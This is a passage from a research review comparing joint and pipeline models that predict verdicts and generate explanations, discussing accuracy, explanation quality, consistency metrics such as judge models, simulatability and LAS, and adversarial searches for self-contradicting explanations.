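| PUBHEALTH, Flan-T5 | Cekinel and Karagoz | 76.64% | 73.56% | +3.08 |

The last four rows need caution because Cekinel and Karagoz warn that their results fluctuated a lot with the training settings. When they varied the loss weights and the size of one classifier layer on PUBHEALTH, the joint model's macro F1 ranged from 44.73% to 60.93%. The score they report for the joint T5 model is the highest of these, but it is still 0.15 points below the verdict-only model's. With a range this wide, a difference of one to three points could depend on how thoroughly they tuned each model.

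### Accuracy in larger language models

Recent work with larger models has mostly been about how to use explanations in training without losing accuracy. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as stance detection and topic classification. They tried several ways of combining labels with machine-written explanations. The table gives scores for models of 0.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, averaged over five tasks with three training runs for each.

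| What the model learns to output | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Label, then explanation | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Explanation, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Label and explanation in separate responses, one loss | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Label and explanation in separate responses, two losses | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

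Only the last method beat training on labels alone at every size. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the loss is calculated. The usual language-model loss is an average over all tokens, so a one-token label with a 49-token explanation contributes only 2% of the total. Their successful method averages the label loss and the explanation loss separately, then adds them. It also has the model produce the label and the explanation in separate responses to the same input, so neither output depends on the other. This is still joint training because one set of weights learns both tasks, but this arrangement does the least to keep the outputs consistent.

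Putting the explanation first was the least accurate option at every model size. To find out why, Shi and colleagues examined cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model was right when it gave the label directly but wrong when it explained first. Most of the errors came from misreading the text rather than faulty logic. When explaining, the model typically worked through the whole passage, which gave it more chances to misread something.

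*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy when a model explains before predicting a disease from a patient's record. Accuracy recovered when the same explanations came after the label. The proposed cause is that the training explanations relied on the correct label, which the model doesn't have when it writes its own explanations.

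The order of verdict and evidence has a less consistent effect when models are only prompted. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both now several generations old, on datasets that include scientific and health claims. GPT-4 was mostly more accurate when it gave its verdict before the supporting evidence, while order made no significant difference for Gemini.

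A gain in accuracy from training on explanations doesn't show that the model uses their arguments. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews experiments in which most of this gain remained after researchers shuffled the words of each explanation, which removed its argument. A few words linking the input to the label worked as well as the full explanation.

These results may lead developers to choose designs that are accurate but not especially consistent. When a model produces its verdict before its explanation, errors in the explanation can't affect the verdict, but the two may conflict.

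### Quality of the explanations

The largest reported difference in explanation quality favours the pipeline. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs and scored 34.68% of the joint model's as correct, compared with 64.27% for their best pipeline.

However, the best pipeline had an attention mechanism, which lets a decoder focus on particular words of the premise and hypothesis, and the joint model did not. A pipeline without attention scored 49.8%, so attention accounts for about half the gap between the best pipeline and the joint model. Camburu and colleagues also chose the joint model's settings for label accuracy and the pipelines' settings for how well they predicted the words of human explanations. As a result, the joint model's decoder was half the size of the pipelines'.

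The grading favours the joint model in one respect, because its 34.68% covers only the 80 pairs it labelled correctly. If its other 20 explanations were all wrong, as Camburu and colleagues assumed, its score over all 100 pairs would be about 28%. However, the grades come from a small sample and one training run of each model. If each explanation is treated as simply right or wrong, the 15-point gap between the joint model and the pipeline without attention has a margin of error of about 14 points. This is reasonable evidence that the joint model explained less well, but it doesn't show that joint training was the cause.

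In fact-checking, the results depend on how researchers measure the quality of explanations. Atanasova and colleagues used ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a model's explanation and a reference text. Their joint model scored slightly lower than the separate one on single-word overlap (35.13 against 35.70). But when three people ranked explanations for 40 claims, they placed the joint model's ahead on coverage and overall quality.

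One of the claims was that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress, having missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter of 2012. The separate model's explanation ended with the unanswered question "But what about the other part of Sebring's claim". The joint model instead picked a sentence confirming that Moore had missed the most votes in the state's delegation that quarter, and another that gave a much lower figure for the full session. A reader needs both facts to understand PolitiFact's rating of "mostly true".

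The human ratings are weaker evidence than this example. The average rank for overall quality was 1.90 for the joint model and 2.03 for the separate one, where 1 is best, but one of the three annotators preferred the separate model, and agreement among annotators was low. The separate model ranked slightly better for avoiding redundancy and contradictions, although the annotators did not agree at all about contradictions.

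Atanasova and colleagues then asked annotators to judge each claim true or false on the basis of an explanation. Both annotators chose the correct answer for 30.0% of the joint model's explanations and 23.7% of the separate model's. These percentages suggest 80 explanations per model, so the difference would be about five explanations. The test compared the annotators' answers with the correct label, not with the model's verdict. Since the joint model's verdicts were often wrong, an explanation that led annotators to the right answer could easily have contradicted the model's verdict.

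In Cekinel and Karagoz's experiments, the effect of joint training on explanation quality also depended on the base model. On PUBHEALTH, joint training raised T5's single-word ROUGE score from 30.90 to 32.55 but lowered Flan-T5's from 33.50 to 32.38, the reverse of its effect on accuracy. ROUGE scores followed the same pattern on e-FEVER. Letting the loss weights adjust during training eliminated Flan-T5's drop on e-FEVER, but it also removed most of the gain in accuracy. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the balance between the two losses as well as on the base model.

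Wiegreffe and colleagues measured an explanation's quality by how well it indicates the correct label. They trained a model to predict labels from human-written explanations, then tested this label predictor on explanations from the joint model and from the pipeline. It predicted the correct label for 90.52% of the joint model's explanations on e-SNLI and 62.00% on the first version of CoS-E, compared with 89.11% and 53.47% for the pipeline's.

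They conclude that labels help a model learn to write good explanations. The pipeline's explanation model never receives labels, in training or in use, so it must implicitly infer which answer to support. This is harder on CoS-E, where the answer choices change from question to question, than on e-SNLI, which has three labels and far more examples of each. But the joint model both learns from labels and generates each explanation after its own predicted label. A separate explanation model that received the predicted label might do just as well.

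These figures don't show how often the joint model's label and explanation agree. On e-SNLI, its label was correct for 90.81% of pairs, and its explanation indicated the correct label for 90.52%. Depending on how often the errors fell on the same pairs, the two could agree on anywhere from 81.3% to 99.7% of pairs. The pipeline's verdict and explanation always agree by this measure, because the second model infers the verdict from the explanation. They agree even if the pipeline's explanations are worse and its answers less accurate than the joint model's.

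### The E-BART judge experiment

Brand and colleagues compared agreement directly by training a judge model, a separate BART classifier that predicts which verdict an explanation supports. They trained it on e-FEVER claims paired with their reference explanations, using the dataset's labels as the correct answers. They then gave the judge the development-set claims with E-BART's generated explanations and counted how often its verdict matched E-BART's. They did the same for Separate-BART. They trained all the models on the version of e-FEVER without null explanations.

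| | E-BART | Separate-BART |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the model's verdict, all claims | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Judge agrees, without "not enough information" claims | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| Model's verdict is correct, all claims | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Model's verdict is correct, without "not enough information" claims | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Brand and colleagues take the higher agreement as an indication that joint training makes the outputs more consistent, but add that it is "not conclusive proof". *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) restates the experiment with a similar caveat. The abstract of the journal version, *A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Brand, Roitero and colleagues, 2022), omits the caveat and states that verdicts and explanations are more coherent when a model generates them jointly.

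The gap is small, at 10 fewer apparent mismatches per 1,000 claims, or 14 fewer without the "not enough information" class. Neither Brand and colleagues nor Soprano reports a significance test for it. The choice of claims alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If null explanations are as common in the development set as in the training set, excluding them leaves about 14,000 claims, and a one-point gap would be around two and a half standard errors. Training is a bigger source of uncertainty, because each model seems to have been trained only once, and a different random seed could widen the gap or remove it.

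Accuracy doesn't explain the gap either. A more accurate model's verdicts and explanations tend to match more often, because correct outputs agree with each other, but Separate-BART was more accurate than E-BART. This slightly strengthens the case for E-BART.

Separate-BART reached nearly as much agreement as E-BART, with the judge agreeing with its verdicts on 85.8% of claims. That is more often than the verdicts were correct, so on at least 6.9% of claims the judge agreed with a verdict that the dataset counts as wrong. Separate-BART's two networks don't exchange any information, but they started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same claims, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Doubtful labels would have a similar effect. On a claim like the one about Marnie, both networks could reasonably treat the evidence as a refutation, and so agree with each other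 but not with the dataset.

The judge also makes mistakes, and Brand and colleagues do not report its accuracy. Misclassifying an explanation can create an apparent mismatch or hide a real one. Because the judge receives the claim as well as the explanation, it may sometimes classify from the claim alone. For example, a word like "incapable" might lead it to choose "refuted" regardless of the explanation. Its errors may not affect both models equally. E-BART's explanations are slightly closer in wording to the reference explanations the judge was trained on, which could make them a little easier to classify.

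Even if the gap is real, it may not come from joint training. E-BART computes its verdict after the decoder has processed the finished explanation, while Separate-BART's classifier never receives an explanation. E-BART's verdict can therefore depend on its explanation, and that alone could produce the extra agreement. The models also differed in effective batch size, 32 for the separate classifier and 4 for E-BART, because of convergence problems.

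Two more controls would help to separate these effects. One is a separately trained classifier that receives the claim, the evidence and the generated explanation. If it matched E-BART's agreement, sharing a network would have added nothing. The other is a joint model that computes its verdict without access to the explanation. If its verdicts and explanations still agreed more than Separate-BART's, that would be much better evidence for shared training. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) sets out a related design for questions about images, in which each training example appears both with the answer first and with the explanation first, and nothing else changes. Adding a judge to such an experiment could show how much agreement depends on writing the explanation first.

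More recent support for the link between joint training and agreement is fairly thin. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* says that coupling the two tasks "can improve answer–explanation consistency", but one of the two works it cites for this is Kumar and Talukdar's NILE, which Wiegreffe and colleagues classify as a pipeline. *SMARTER* (2025) trained language models to detect toxic text and explain their labels. GPT-4o-mini judged that more than 96% of the explanations supported the label, and its judgements closely matched one researcher's on 150 samples. But *SMARTER* had no separately trained models for comparison, so this result can't show what joint training contributed. It also found that switching between two training methods changed the rate of contradictions by 2–3%, which is at least as large as the gap between E-BART and Separate-BART.

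*REFLEX* (2025) first trains a language model with the standard loss to generate verdicts and explanations jointly. A separate stage then adjusts the model's internal activations to make the explanations consistent with the verdicts.

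## Measuring whether an explanation supports its verdict

The one-point gap between E-BART and Separate-BART depends on a judge model that makes mistakes, so the agreement figures only estimate how often the verdict and explanation match. Researchers have also measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the verdict, and whether its sentences logically imply the claim. All of these measures can give a high score to an explanation that is useless or supports the wrong verdict.

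### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

Suppose there are only two possible verdicts. Let c be the share of explanations that really do support the model's verdict, and let a be the judge's accuracy, the share of explanations it classifies correctly. The judge agrees with the model if the explanation supports the verdict and the judge classifies it correctly, or if the explanation supports the other verdict and the judge gets it wrong. If the judge is equally accurate in both situations,

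observed agreement = c · a + (1 − c) · (1 − a)

and solving for c gives

c = (observed agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

E-BART's observed agreement was 91.8% with the "not enough information" claims excluded. If we assume the judge's accuracy was 0.95, the true match rate is (0.918 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 96.4%. The same correction raises Separate-BART from 90.4% to 94.9%, so the gap grows from 1.4 points to 1.6.

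On these figures, 964 of every 1,000 E-BART outputs match, and the judge wrongly flags about 48 of them. It also correctly flags about 34 of the 36 real mismatches. More than half of the roughly 82 flagged outputs are therefore false positives, so reading them would be an unreliable way to learn how E-BART contradicts itself.

The match rate is 91.8% if the judge is perfect, but 100% if the judge is only 91.8% accurate, so E-BART might contradict itself on one claim in twelve or not at all. With three verdicts, a judge that misreads a mismatched explanation may choose the third verdict instead of the model's. If the judge's errors divide evenly between the two wrong verdicts, the last term in the formula halves, and E-BART's 86.8% on all claims becomes 91.1% at a judge accuracy of 0.95.

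The judge may also be less accurate on mismatches than on matches, particularly if it classifies from the claim alone and relies on the same cue as the model. Suppose it is right on 95% of matching outputs but 50% of mismatched ones. Then c = (0.918 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 92.9%, which is close to the uncorrected 91.8%.

It is unclear whether E-BART's judge could take this shortcut. Brand and colleagues say they gave it claims paired with explanations, but Soprano describes a judge that predicts the verdict "based solely on its explanation". Hiding the claim removes the shortcut but makes some explanations impossible to classify. For example, the fact that Janet Leigh wrote four books refutes the claim that she was incapable of writing, but it would support the claim that she was an author.

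A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, and the same correction applies. *SMARTER* checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a researcher on 150 samples. If about 96% of those explanations supported their labels, as in the full results, only about six samples contained a real mismatch. A judge that always answered "supports" would have matched the researcher on the other 144. A more informative check would include many explanations deliberately attached to the wrong label and measure how often the judge detects the mismatch. A large model may also be able to predict whether a claim is true without the explanation, which gives it another shortcut.

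### Simulatability

Simulatability is the improvement in an observer's predictions of the model's verdict when the observer also receives the explanation. The observer, or simulator, can be a person or another model. If ŷ is the model's verdict and ê its explanation,

simulatability = Acc(ŷ | x, ê) − Acc(ŷ | x)

The first term is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation, and the second is its accuracy with the input alone. The simulator has to predict the model's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. This avoids a problem that *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out in measures of overlap with human explanations. If the right answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation for A will score higher than one for B because it is closer to the human explanation, even though it contradicts the model's answer.

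Hase and colleagues used T5 as the simulator and trained it on the verdicts and explanations of the model under study. During training, they randomly hid either the input or the explanation. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and predicted less accurately from the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. That would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

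A simulator trained on a model's own explanations can learn patterns that don't help a reader. For example, if a model's explanations mentioned the weather whenever its verdict was "refuted", the simulator would learn the association and simulatability would be high. E-BART's judge was trained on reference explanations, so it would probably not detect this association.

Label leakage is a more common problem. One e-SNLI premise describes a man of the cloth putting a black substance on a man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The label is neutral, and the human explanation is "You can not infer they are at church". The explanation does little more than restate the label, but it gets full credit because the simulator predicted the label correctly with it and incorrectly without it.

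### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They do not consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good explanation usually makes the answer obvious. Their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) metric measures the benefit of leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and weights the two groups equally.

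An explanation counts as leaking (k = 1) if the simulator can predict the verdict from the explanation alone, and as non-leaking (k = 0) if it cannot. LAS₁ is the simulatability of the leaking group and LAS₀ that of the non-leaking group. The final score is

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

An invented set of 1,000 outputs shows the effect:

| Explanations | Outputs | Simulator right without explanation | Simulator right with explanation | Gain in points |
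|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 810 | 891 | +9.0 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 70 | 60 | −10.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 951 | +7.1 |

Plain simulatability is 7.1 points, but LAS is (9.0 − 10.0) / 2, or −0.5. The 100 non-leaking explanations lower the simulator's accuracy, and they get half the weight in LAS although they are a tenth of the data. This equal weighting also makes LAS unstable when few explanations are non-leaking.

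Hase and colleagues used LAS to compare two joint models with two "serial-task" systems. In a serial-task system, one T5 learns to write explanations, and a second then learns to answer with those explanations in its input. One joint model and one serial-task system write explanations without access to an answer. The other two write an explanation for a given answer, and the serial-task system does this for every possible answer, much as NILE does. The scores below are for e-SNLI and the first version of CoS-E, with 95% margins of error.

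| Source of the explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Simulator accuracy with explanation, e-SNLI | Simulator accuracy with explanation, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36% | 90.11% |
| Joint, without the answer | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72% | 81.05% |
| Joint, given the answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97% | 92.31% |
| Serial, without the answer | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87% | 82.21% |
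| Serial, given the answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84% | 88.53% |

The joint model that explains without seeing the answer produces its verdict and explanation in parallel. Its negative scores come from non-leaking explanations, which tended to make the simulator mispredict the model's verdict. Sharing a network was evidently not enough to keep the two outputs consistent. Letting the same kind of model see its own answer before explaining raised LAS by 20 points on e-SNLI and 6 on CoS-E.

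The serial systems scored higher than the corresponding joint models in every comparison, and did so again when Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random seeds. The E-BART experiment had the opposite result, with the joint model doing better. In both experiments, though, the better system was the one whose classifier had access to the explanation. That access may matter more than whether the two tasks share a network.

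The size of the differences is less certain than their direction. Across the three seeds, the first joint model's score on e-SNLI was −15.83, −5.55 and −4.66. Scores also changed with the simulator. When Hase and colleagues replaced T5 with RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained model, the score for the same human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09.

To check the automatic simulator, three of the researchers took its place on 600 examples. They agreed with T5 on whether the explanation leaked the answer in 468 cases, but on whether it helped, hurt or made no difference in only 351. They often disagreed because T5 needed an explanation for something a person could work out from the input. Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality were unrelated to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation leaked the answer.

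Hase and colleagues also trained joint models to make their explanations more useful to a simulator, with a penalty for leakage. Under the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, an increase from −15.83 to −10.08 for the first joint model on e-SNLI. The score was still negative, meaning that the explanations reduced the simulator's accuracy on this measure.

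### Checking whether the explanation implies the claim

Fact-checking researchers have often used an inference model instead of a simulator. It takes a sentence from the explanation as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Kotonya and Toni define three properties on this basis:

- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence in the explanation entails the claim.
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence in the explanation contradicts the claim.
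- **Local coherence:** no two sentences in the explanation contradict each other.

A dataset's score on each is the percentage of explanations that satisfy the property.

False claims are an obvious difficulty, since a good explanation of why a claim is false should contradict it. Kotonya and Toni therefore treat a contradiction as neutral if the dataset labels the claim false. They leave entailments unchanged, on the grounds that they cannot verify whether the entailment has anything to do with the claim's veracity. Applied sentence by sentence, the rule has odd results:

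| Sentence about a claim labelled false | Counts as | Strong global coherence | Weak global coherence | Supports the verdict "false"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the claim | Neutral | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Neutral | Neutral | Fails | Passes | No |
| Entails the claim | Entailment | Passes | Passes | No, it supports "true" |

Every explanation of a false claim passes weak global coherence, even one that supports the claim. Strong global coherence is worse, because the only explanations of false claims that pass it are those that support the wrong verdict. For example, one false claim in PUBHEALTH is that Obamacare requires patients aged 76 and older to be admitted to hospital by their primary care physicians if Medicare is to cover them. The journalists' explanation fails strong global coherence because it directly refutes the claim, stating that Obamacare does not require this.

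The rule also uses the dataset's label rather than the model's verdict. If a model wrongly answers "true" and its explanation refutes the claim, the verdict and explanation clearly conflict, but the output still passes weak global coherence. A measure of agreement would require entailment when the model answers "true" and contradiction when it answers "false".

Gurrapu, Huang and Batarseh (2023) had the same difficulty in *ExClaim*, which has no special rule for false claims. They tested whether 601 explanations entailed their claims and found 27.9% entailment, 42.0% neutral and 29.9% contradiction. Their dataset has almost equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, and the totals combine the two. Without separate results for each verdict, the contradictions could all be successful refutations or all be explanations that undermine a verdict of "supports".

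The inference models also introduce errors. Kotonya and Toni had five annotators assess the journalists' explanations for 25 claims, and ran three inference models on the whole test set. Strong global coherence was 76.8% based on the annotators' answers, but between 1.3% and 8.7% based on the models' output. A single sentence rarely implies a whole claim, and the annotators were judging relevance to the claim, which is a looser standard than implication.

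Kotonya and Toni conclude that inference models are reliable for the other two properties, and *RU22Fact* (2024), which applies the measures to claims about the war in Ukraine, repeats this conclusion. The evidence that they are reliable for weak global coherence is thin. The annotators gave one explanation model 88.8% and another 76.8%, but no inference model's scores for the two differed by even one point. The annotators also agreed with each other only modestly, so it is hard to say which result is wrong.

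Local coherence depends partly on length. Suppose an inference model wrongly labels 5% of sentence pairs as contradictions, with independent errors. A three-sentence explanation has three pairs and passes 86% of the time, while a six-sentence explanation has 15 pairs and passes only 46% of the time, even if neither contains a real contradiction.

This may explain part of a large difference that Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) found in *Tell Me Why* when they prompted language models to explain PUBHEALTH claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 42.1% on local coherence when it explained a given verdict, but 81.9% when it produced both the verdict and the explanation. Across all models, explanations averaged 123 words in the first task and 94 in the second.

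*Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) extends the definition of local coherence to cover contradictions among any number of statements. For example, an explanation might contain three statements: a clinic opens only on weekdays, it gave a vaccine during opening hours, and it gave that vaccine on a Sunday. Any two of these can be true, but not all three. The extended definition excludes such explanations, but it tests only whether an explanation's statements are consistent with each other, so an explanation can satisfy it and still support the wrong verdict.

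Zarharan and colleagues' human evaluation shows that automatic scores can be misleading. Llama-70B with a few examples in its prompt had the highest weak global coherence of all the model settings they tested, at 94.3%. But when annotators checked 52 of its explanations for missing information, added information and whether the right verdict was clear, only 32.7% passed all three checks, the lowest share of any model they assessed. One claim said the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert programme for missing children because of a government shutdown. Llama-70B's entire explanation was "The Amber Alert program was not shut down during the government shutdown". GPT-4, prompted without examples, explained that individual states run the system and that only a federal web page had closed.

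### Agreement between the parts of a claim and the whole

*LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2020) divides a claim into phrases and gives each phrase its own verdict. These verdicts serve as the explanation, which avoids having to interpret free text. For "Donald Trump won the 2020 election", the phrases are "Donald Trump", "won" and "the 2020 election", and the system should mark "won" as refuted.

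The phrase verdicts imply a verdict on the claim. The claim is supported if every phrase is supported and refuted if at least one phrase is refuted. Otherwise there is not enough information. Chen and colleagues also use a version with probabilities:

p(supported) = product of all the phrases' probabilities of being supported

p(refuted) = 1 − product of all the phrases' probabilities of not being refuted

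p(not enough information) = the remainder

Suppose the three phrases have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 of being refuted. The claim's probability of being refuted is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95), or about 0.91. LOREN's agreement score is the percentage of claims for which the verdict calculated this way matches the system's final verdict. Chen and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness.

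FEVER has no labels for individual phrases, so the system learns these labels indirectly. One term in its training loss, weighted by λ, penalises final verdicts that differ from the verdict the phrases imply.

| λ | Accuracy of the final verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.10% | 53.90% |
| 0.3 | 80.98% | 93.14% |
| 0.5 | 81.14% | 96.11% |
| 0.7 | 80.92% | 96.79% |
| 0.9 | 80.28% | 98.43% |

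Without the penalty, the final verdict was just as accurate but was inconsistent with the phrases on nearly half the claims. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the parts of an output are consistent. The penalty raised agreement by more than 40 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

However, high agreement did not guarantee useful explanations. Chen and colleagues identified the false phrases in 100 refuted claims by hand and checked whether LOREN found them. In the standard version, 75.8% of the phrases it marked as refuted were false. They then trained a version with the starting assumption that all three phrase verdicts were equally likely. Agreement rose slightly, from 96.11% to 97.08%, but only 34.1% of the phrases it marked as refuted were false. This version had learned to give every phrase in a claim the same verdict, which guarantees agreement without locating the error.

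When the LOREN system processes a new claim, it alternates between predicting the final verdict from its verdicts on the claim's phrases and predicting those phrase verdicts from the final verdict, until both stop changing. The phrase verdicts, which serve as the explanation, therefore depend partly on the verdict they are meant to explain.

### Do the metrics measure the right thing?

*FRAME* tests the metrics themselves, concentrating on simulatability. It sets three requirements, which it calls axioms:

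1. A metric should give its highest score when the explanation is simply the model's own verdict, since nothing is more consistent with a verdict than the verdict itself.
2. The score should stay the same if the explanation's wording changes but its meaning does not, and it should change if the meaning does.
3. The score should not depend on how accurate the model is.

*FRAME* applies these to four kinds of simulator. The first is the model under study. The second and third are separate pretrained models, one trained to predict the correct labels, as in Wiegreffe and colleagues' work, and the other to predict the studied model's verdicts, as in Hase and colleagues'. The fourth, which *FRAME* introduces, also learns the studied model's verdicts but has no pretraining. In the e-SNLI results below, the explanation is always the studied model's verdict or an altered version of it. A good metric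 should score high in the first two columns and low in the last.

| Simulator | Simulatability of the verdict itself | Change when the meaning changes | Difference between the model's right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.27 | 12.50 | 6.81 |
| Pretrained, learns correct labels | −1.70 | 40.53 | 20.18 |
| Pretrained, learns the model's verdicts | 9.10 | 5.23 | 32.97 |
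| Not pretrained, learns the model's verdicts | 54.77 | 40.83 | 1.85 |

None of the first three satisfied all the requirements on any of the three datasets. The simulator without pretraining did best on the first and third requirements on every dataset, but on CoS-E the simulator that learned correct labels was much more sensitive to changes in meaning.

The gain of 54.77 is less impressive than it looks. A simulator that receives the verdict should be right nearly every time, so its gain is roughly 100 minus its accuracy from the input alone. This implies that the third simulator could predict about 91% of verdicts from the input alone, and the fourth only about 45%. Removing the pretraining increases the possible gain mainly by making the simulator worse at the task.

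*FRAME* also reproduced the comparison with human simulators. Five annotators predicted a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions. To imitate a simulator without pretraining, the researchers moved every letter one place along the alphabet, and the annotators had to learn from a few examples. Receiving the model's answer improved their predictions by 71.6 points with the scrambled text and 51.6 with ordinary English, presumably because they could predict little from the scrambled questions alone.

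The first axiom makes sense for a measure of consistency, but it also shows why consistency is a poor goal on its own. An explanation consisting only of the word "refuted" gets the highest possible score even though it explains nothing. *FRAME* concludes that such explanations reveal very little about how a model or a person reasons, and that researchers should look beyond this kind of metric.

The other measures have the same weakness. A competent judge would agree with a model that only restated its verdicts. Leakage adjustment doesn't reliably help either. If every explanation restates the verdict, all of them leak, so LAS₀ is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty, and LAS₁ is as high as it can be.

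In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) found something close to this in practice. They used a version of e-SNLI with photos as premises, and trained one explanation generator on the photo, the hypothesis and the label, and another on the label alone. The second generator could not describe why a classifier had chosen a label for a particular photo, yet its explanations had a higher LAS (0.068) than the first generator's (0.047).

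Their alternative tests the classifier on a new hypothesis, made by substituting words from the explanation into the original. Suppose a photo entails "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal". The photo should then also entail "The animal is barking at the girl". For a contradiction, the substitution should reverse the verdict. If the photo shows a dog, the hypothesis mentions a cat, and the explanation is that a dog is not a cat, replacing "cat" with "dog" should turn the contradiction into an entailment. If the classifier still answers "contradiction", the explanation did not give the classifier's real reason, or at least not all of it.

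This test ranked the two generators correctly, scoring the one with all the inputs at 0.126 and the one with only the label at −0.245 (the maximum is 1). It works only on explanations that state a relation between two things, and a language model has to rewrite each hypothesis, which introduces errors. Sia and colleagues also checked it against human judgements on rewritten hypotheses. The test predicted fairly well whether the classifier would agree with people, but only after they removed the cases in which people did not give the label that the explanation implied.

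## Searching for inputs that make a model contradict itself

A judge model or a simulator examines one output at a time, so neither can detect contradictions between explanations for different inputs. Finding these requires comparing outputs across inputs, and an ordinary test set is poorly suited to that. SNLI's test set has 9,824 items, which form about 48 million pairs, but nearly all the pairs contain hypotheses about different photos, so their explanations can differ without conflicting.

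In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing the second input themselves. They started from an explanation the model had already given, listed statements that would contradict it, and searched for a new input about the same photo that would make the model produce one of those statements. They tested the e-SNLI pipeline with attention, whose second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. Because this is not a joint model, the results are limited evidence about joint training.

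### What the search holds fixed

The search splits each input x into a context x_c, which stays the same, and a variable part x_v, which changes. In language inference, the premise is the context and the hypothesis is the variable part. In visual question answering, the image would be the context and the question the variable part. Keeping the context fixed ensures that both explanations describe the same scene.

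Some statements contradict each other in any context, such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person". A search for such contradictions could change the premise as well as the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues changed only the hypothesis and left changing the premise to future work.

In Camburu and colleagues' search, the new hypothesis doesn't have to resemble the old one, and the right verdict can change between the two inputs, but the explanations must be incompatible. Most adversarial searches, which look for inputs that make a model fail, instead apply a small edit that should leave the right answer unchanged. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces words in questions about images with near-synonyms. When asked why a woman was "wearing" goggles, the model answered that she was protecting her eyes. When asked why she was "using"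 them, it answered "to photograph because the woman is using a camera". The second answer is clearly bad, but a woman can wear goggles and use a camera, so the two explanations are not strictly contradictory.

These searches also have to make the model produce a particular sentence in full, which is hard. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on summarisation models that only had to force certain words into the output. It succeeded 99% of the time with one required word and 37% of the time with three.

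### The search, step by step

Camburu and colleagues illustrate part of the procedure with the premise "A dog is in the park" and the hypothesis "An animal is in the park". Suppose the model answers entailment and explains, "Dog is a type of animal". Their example ends after step 3 below, so the new hypothesis and the model's replies in steps 4 to 6 are invented.

1. Train a reverse model. The original network turns a premise and a hypothesis into an explanation. The reverse model R takes the premise and the explanation and recovers the hypothesis, so that R(x_c, e) = x_v. From "A dog is in the park" and "Dog is a type of animal", it should produce something like "An animal is in the park".

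2. Remove negations. The search deletes "not" or "n't" from the explanation, one occurrence at a time, so "A dog is not a cat" would become "A dog is a cat". The example has no negation to remove. The search never adds one, because the result might be ungrammatical.

3. Swap templates. This step exploits the stock patterns in e-SNLI's explanations. Camburu and colleagues listed 13 patterns for entailment, six for neutral and nine for contradiction, not counting small variations. "Dog is a type of animal" fits the entailment pattern "X is a type of Y", with X = dog and Y = animal. Putting these words into the neutral and contradiction patterns gives 15 statements, including "not all dog are animal" and "dog is not animal".

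4. Generate new inputs. The reverse model receives the original premise with each statement in turn. For "dog is not animal", it might write the hypothesis "The animal is in the park".

5. Query the original model. It receives "A dog is in the park" with the new hypothesis, and outputs a new explanation.

6. Check for a match. If the new explanation is "dog is not animal", or any other statement on the list from steps 2 and 3, the search records a contradictory pair. If it is "A dog is an animal", the attempt has failed. If it is "A dog is a plant", the model has contradicted itself, but the search misses it because that statement isn't on the list.

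The reverse model reproduced the original hypothesis word for word on 32.78% of the test set. This is accurate enough, because the search can use any realistic hypothesis that makes the model contradict itself. The reverse model also handled ungrammatical statements like "not all dog are animal", because it had learned to output hypotheses written by people.

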